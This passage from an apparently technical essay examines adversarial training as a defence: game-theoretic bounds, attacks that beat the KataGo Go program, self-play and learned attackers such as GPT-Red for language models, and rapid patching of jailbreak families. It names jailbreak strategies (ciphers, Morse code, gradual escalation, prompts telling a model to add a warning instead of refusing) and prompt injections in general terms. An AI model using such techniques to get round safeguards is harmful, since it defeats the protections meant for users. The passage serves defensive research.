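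where $\theta_s$ is the defence from round $s$ and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* introduced this way of approximately solving a game. Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, derives a bound that, with the two players' roles swapped, becomes

$$\max_{1\le i\le N}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_i(\theta_t)\;\le\;V+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

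The left side is the expected loss of the random mixture under the most damaging attack. $V$ is the lowest such loss any mixture of defences could achieve.

In each round of the proof, the best response has a weighted loss of at most $V$. This is because the best mixture of defences loses at most $V$ to any attack, so at least one defence in it loses at most $V$ against the weighted mix of attacks. The weights shift towards the most successful attacks quickly enough that, averaged over all rounds, the weighted loss is at most the square-root term below the loss from the best single attack. So no single attack can average more than $V$ plus that term.

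To bring the mixture within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst case, the developer therefore needs about

$$T=\frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 346 rounds for a thousand attacks and 691 for a million. Making the list a thousand times longer only doubles the number of rounds, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

A two-attack example shows why the developer keeps every defence. Suppose defence A always stops role-play attacks but never stops ciphers, and defence B does the opposite. If the developer releases only one defence, an attacker who knows which one it is can succeed every time. If training picks A in the first round, the weight on ciphers rises, so training picks B in the second round and continues to alternate. The resulting mixture uses each defence half the time, so each attack succeeds half the time.

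### What the bound requires

The bound covers only the attacks on the list, so the list has to be complete. Listing every possible input is impractical because step 3 runs every listed attack in every round. For strings of 20 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, that would mean running about $10^{102}$ attacks per round. The number of rounds is a smaller obstacle because it grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The formula gives about 11,800 rounds at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which would take a lot of compute but is imaginable.

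Each round also has to find a best response, which nobody can guarantee when training a large neural network. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, allow for imperfect training. If each round gets within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest possible weighted loss, the mixture's worst-case loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest worst-case loss of any single defence, plus an error term. With an $\alpha$ of 1.5 and a lowest worst-case loss of 20%, the limit is 30% plus the error. Their error term would take four times as many rounds as Koehler's to shrink to the same size. In tests on corrupted images of characters, their method did better in the worst case than training on the average corruption or on each corruption separately.

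Finally, the defender has to be able to choose a defence at random, and the attacker must not control or predict the choice. If an attack beats a tenth of the defences and the system draws a new one at random for each request, an attacker who repeats the request ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who downloads an open-weight mixture of defences has all of them and can choose to run the weakest.

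Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single defence with the same guarantee is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every problem. For many prediction tasks, the developer can instead average the defences' outputs and keep the guarantee, but this could require running all 346 models on every input.

### Learning from an attacker without a list

Developers usually have an attack procedure rather than a complete list of possible attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) ask what a learner can guarantee if it doesn't know which changes to the input are possible and can only query an attacker.

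Montasser and colleagues begin with a perfect attacker. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the attacker either returns a change that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists. A simple algorithm goes through the training examples, updates the classifier after every successful attack, and stops when it completes a full pass without one. They prove that this also works on new examples from the same distribution, for any set of possible changes, provided some candidate classifier withstands all of those changes.

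The number of successful attacks the learner must see depends on the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing examples one at a time. This number is small for a finite set of candidate classifiers. Suppose there are a million candidates and the learner classifies by majority vote among those that remain. Every successful attack fools at least half of them, and the learner discards those. After at most 19 successful attacks, only the robust candidate can be left.

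This number looks far better than the earlier 337 random attacks for a million candidates, but it counts only successful attacks. The limit also becomes useless for large networks, as the earlier formula did. Counting every setting of eight billion 16-bit weights as a candidate gives a limit of 128 billion successful attacks.

An easy learning problem can become hard when the attacker's possible changes are unknown. For example, filters that block any message whose score exceeds a cut-off have a VC dimension of 1 however fine the scale, so the cut-off is easy to learn from random examples. But Montasser and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for robustness can grow with the logarithm of the number of possible cut-offs. If the scale has unlimited precision, no finite number of queries is enough in the worst case.

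Real attack procedures sometimes miss a weakness. If the attacker doesn't learn or change over time, the learner can keep a classifier that survives enough attacks in a row, and the Littlestone dimension again limits how many queries this takes. However, the guarantee covers only the attacker the learner queried, and a stronger one may succeed much more often.

Montasser and colleagues also consider a learner that keeps updating after release. If the learner receives each successful attack with its correct label, the number of successes is at most the Littlestone dimension, even if the attacker invents new methods. This guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to the model, unlike the guarantee from querying an imperfect attacker before release. However, it requires the developer to notice each success and retrain.

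### Patching a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good test of training in rounds because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the programs play far better than people, and a lost game is an unambiguous failure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs (2022)* nevertheless found an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, with a strategy that loses to human amateurs. In this strategy, known as the cyclic attack, the adversary lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones, then captures the ring of KataGo's stones around it.

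In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained each new adversary in games against a frozen copy of the defended program. The adversary could query the program's network but could not see its weights. They measured the program's thinking time in visits, the number of search steps before each move. KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits.

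KataGo's developer made the first defence. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The table shows how adversaries trained against successive versions of KataGo performed. The compute figures include the compute used to train the earlier adversaries that the new ones started from.

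| Version of KataGo | Adversary trained against it | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Cyclic variant | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | Cyclic variant | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
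| May 2024 | Another cyclic variant | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

The gift attack belongs to a new family, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and from the latest cyclic variant. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic variant's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary in the last row, which took less than a third as much fine-tuning as the variant it replaced.

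The patches therefore worked very well against attacks the developer had seen, much like the schedule that Tamirisa and colleagues added to TAR. But they did not steadily lower the win rates of newly trained adversaries, which rose from 47% to 75% between the second row and the last. The cyclic attack still worked after more than a year of patches, though the rise doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and KataGo's architecture changed.

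### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained a new adversary against the result. With 16 or more visits, each defended network usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. With 256 visits, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of those games.

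The final network did much worse against three adversaries that it had not trained on:

| Adversary | Share of the network's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next adversary in the series | 26% | not given | 59% | 42% |
| New adversary from an early, non-cyclic start | 5% | 81% | 4% | not given |
| New adversary from the original cyclic attack | 9% | 91% | 5% | not given |

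Nine rounds improved robustness somewhat. The two adversaries trained with less compute almost always lost when the network had 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended network at that setting. But an attacker using about a quarter of the network's compute could still win most of its games. The training also seems to have weakened the network's ordinary play, since the network lost 66% of its games against the version it started from.

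Resistance to known adversaries levelled off near its maximum early on, but progress against new ones was hard to judge because apparent resistance depended heavily on how well the latest adversary had trained. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new adversary did poorly against its target once the network had 16 visits or more. A developer who stopped there might have wrongly concluded that the defence had succeeded, since the ninth adversary beat all the earlier networks too, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. The sixth and eighth had also trained for less than a third as long as the ninth.

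All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks that differed mainly in the size, position and contents of the ring. A person who has learned to stop one can stop the others almost as easily, so they are effectively one adversary for human players. But the network had to learn the variants separately, so they could count as several in the domain shattering dimension, which depends on the candidate models.

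Nine rounds is also very few under the multiplicative-weights bound. For a list of a thousand attacks, the bound guarantees only that the worst case after nine rounds is within 62 percentage points of the best possible. The experiment didn't meet the bound's conditions anyway, because it had no complete list of attacks and kept only the latest network. Running hundreds of rounds would have taken a lot of computing time, mostly for the attacks. Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 days of graphics-processor time, 18 times as much as training the nine defences.

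For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer to learn whether the old architecture had caused the weakness. An adversary fine-tuned against the transformer won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its weakness.

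Enough training may still make an attack require more compute than attackers have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, fine-tuning an adversary against a patched KataGo took more compute for each gain in win rate than attacking an unpatched one. Tseng and colleagues also think training on enough attacks might fully protect a Go program. They recommend finding ways to generate attacks with less compute, such as latent adversarial training, so that developers can produce many more of them.

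### Attackers trained alongside language models

Language-model developers can also train the attacker and defender together. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless request to make it look dangerous. As the defender, it is rewarded for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones. The attacker wins if the defender does the opposite, so a defender that refuses everything loses on the harmless requests.

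The paper proves that, in a simplified version of this game, the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this version, a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores less than zero. If any prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender could gain by refusing.

"Safely" here means safely according to the reward model, which may have blind spots. A model that refuses everything can also satisfy the theorem, so the actual training also rewards useful answers. The paper acknowledges that practical training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. Unlike the multiplicative-weights bound, the theorem doesn't give a number of rounds needed to get close to one.

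In experiments on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. Its attacks were also 17.8% more varied in meaning than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker eventually returned to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. However, most of self-play's attacks still relied on the same few jailbreak strategies.

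Researchers have also applied joint training to tampering. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks (2026)* cites AntiDote, a 2025 method by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal that uses bi-level adversarial training to make language models tamper-resistant.

OpenAI has used learned attackers on the largest scale. Training its attacker, GPT-Red, took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models, and OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play, in which the attacker and defender train against each other, with training against attackers that did not learn. The defender's resistance to held-out direct injections rose fastest and ended highest with self-play. Later versions of the self-play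 attacker were also better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

Wallace and colleagues describe the rise in held-out robustness as roughly monotonic. GPT-Red's success rate at finding new indirect injections also fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. These results are more encouraging than those from Go, but they don't settle how much additional rounds would help, because robustness can keep rising while the gains shrink.

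The comparison with Go also depends on how far the attacker could adapt. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but its training had included only models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, Tseng and colleagues restored their adversaries' win rates by training them further against the defended network. The equivalent test for OpenAI would be to train a new GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure its success rate.

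Fixed sets of attacks provide weaker evidence of how a model would handle adaptive attackers. After the researchers corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 had withstood every attack in a human-written set from a 2025 competition. It also withstood 95.9% of attacks containing text that imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The human-written set shows that the improvements extend beyond GPT-Red's own attacks. But nobody designed the competition attacks around GPT-5.6, just as the earlier Go adversaries had not trained against the final network.

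### Patching a new attack from a few examples

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can also wait for new attacks and respond quickly. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark for this approach with six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, prompts that tell the model to add a warning instead of refusing, and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden subject. The benchmark gives a defence a few successful examples of each strategy, then tests it on new attacks.

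All five of their defences start by having a language model summarise how an observed jailbreak works and write similar ones for other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each strategy. The most effective defence uses these, along with harmless requests, to fine-tune a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the average success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6%. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

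Success rates also fell by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. These attacks are closer to variants of a known family than to new families, although Peng and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. The results therefore show how few real examples a developer may need to cover a family after discovering it, but not that patching six families protects a model against a seventh.

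Generating more variants of each example greatly improved the best defence, more than using a more capable model to write them did. This differs from the experiments in which repetitive attacks added little, probably because the aim here is to cover one family of attacks thoroughly. A developer with a single example of a new jailbreak may get more protection from writing a thousand variants of it than from waiting for a second example.

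The test attacks were fixed sets, so the benchmark does not measure how well the patched classifier holds up when an attacker keeps searching for weaknesses. The KataGo developer's patches also stopped the known adversaries, but new ones followed. Rapid response is designed for a setting where new attacks keep appearing, and it aims to make each successful attack useful for only a short time, much like the learner in Montasser and colleagues' online setting.

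The developer has to notice an attack before patching it. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can identify harmful answers even if a check during the conversation would be too slow or expensive. The approach suits harms that require many successful requests, because the developer can deploy a patch before the attacker has finished, but it can't prevent serious harm that takes only one answer.
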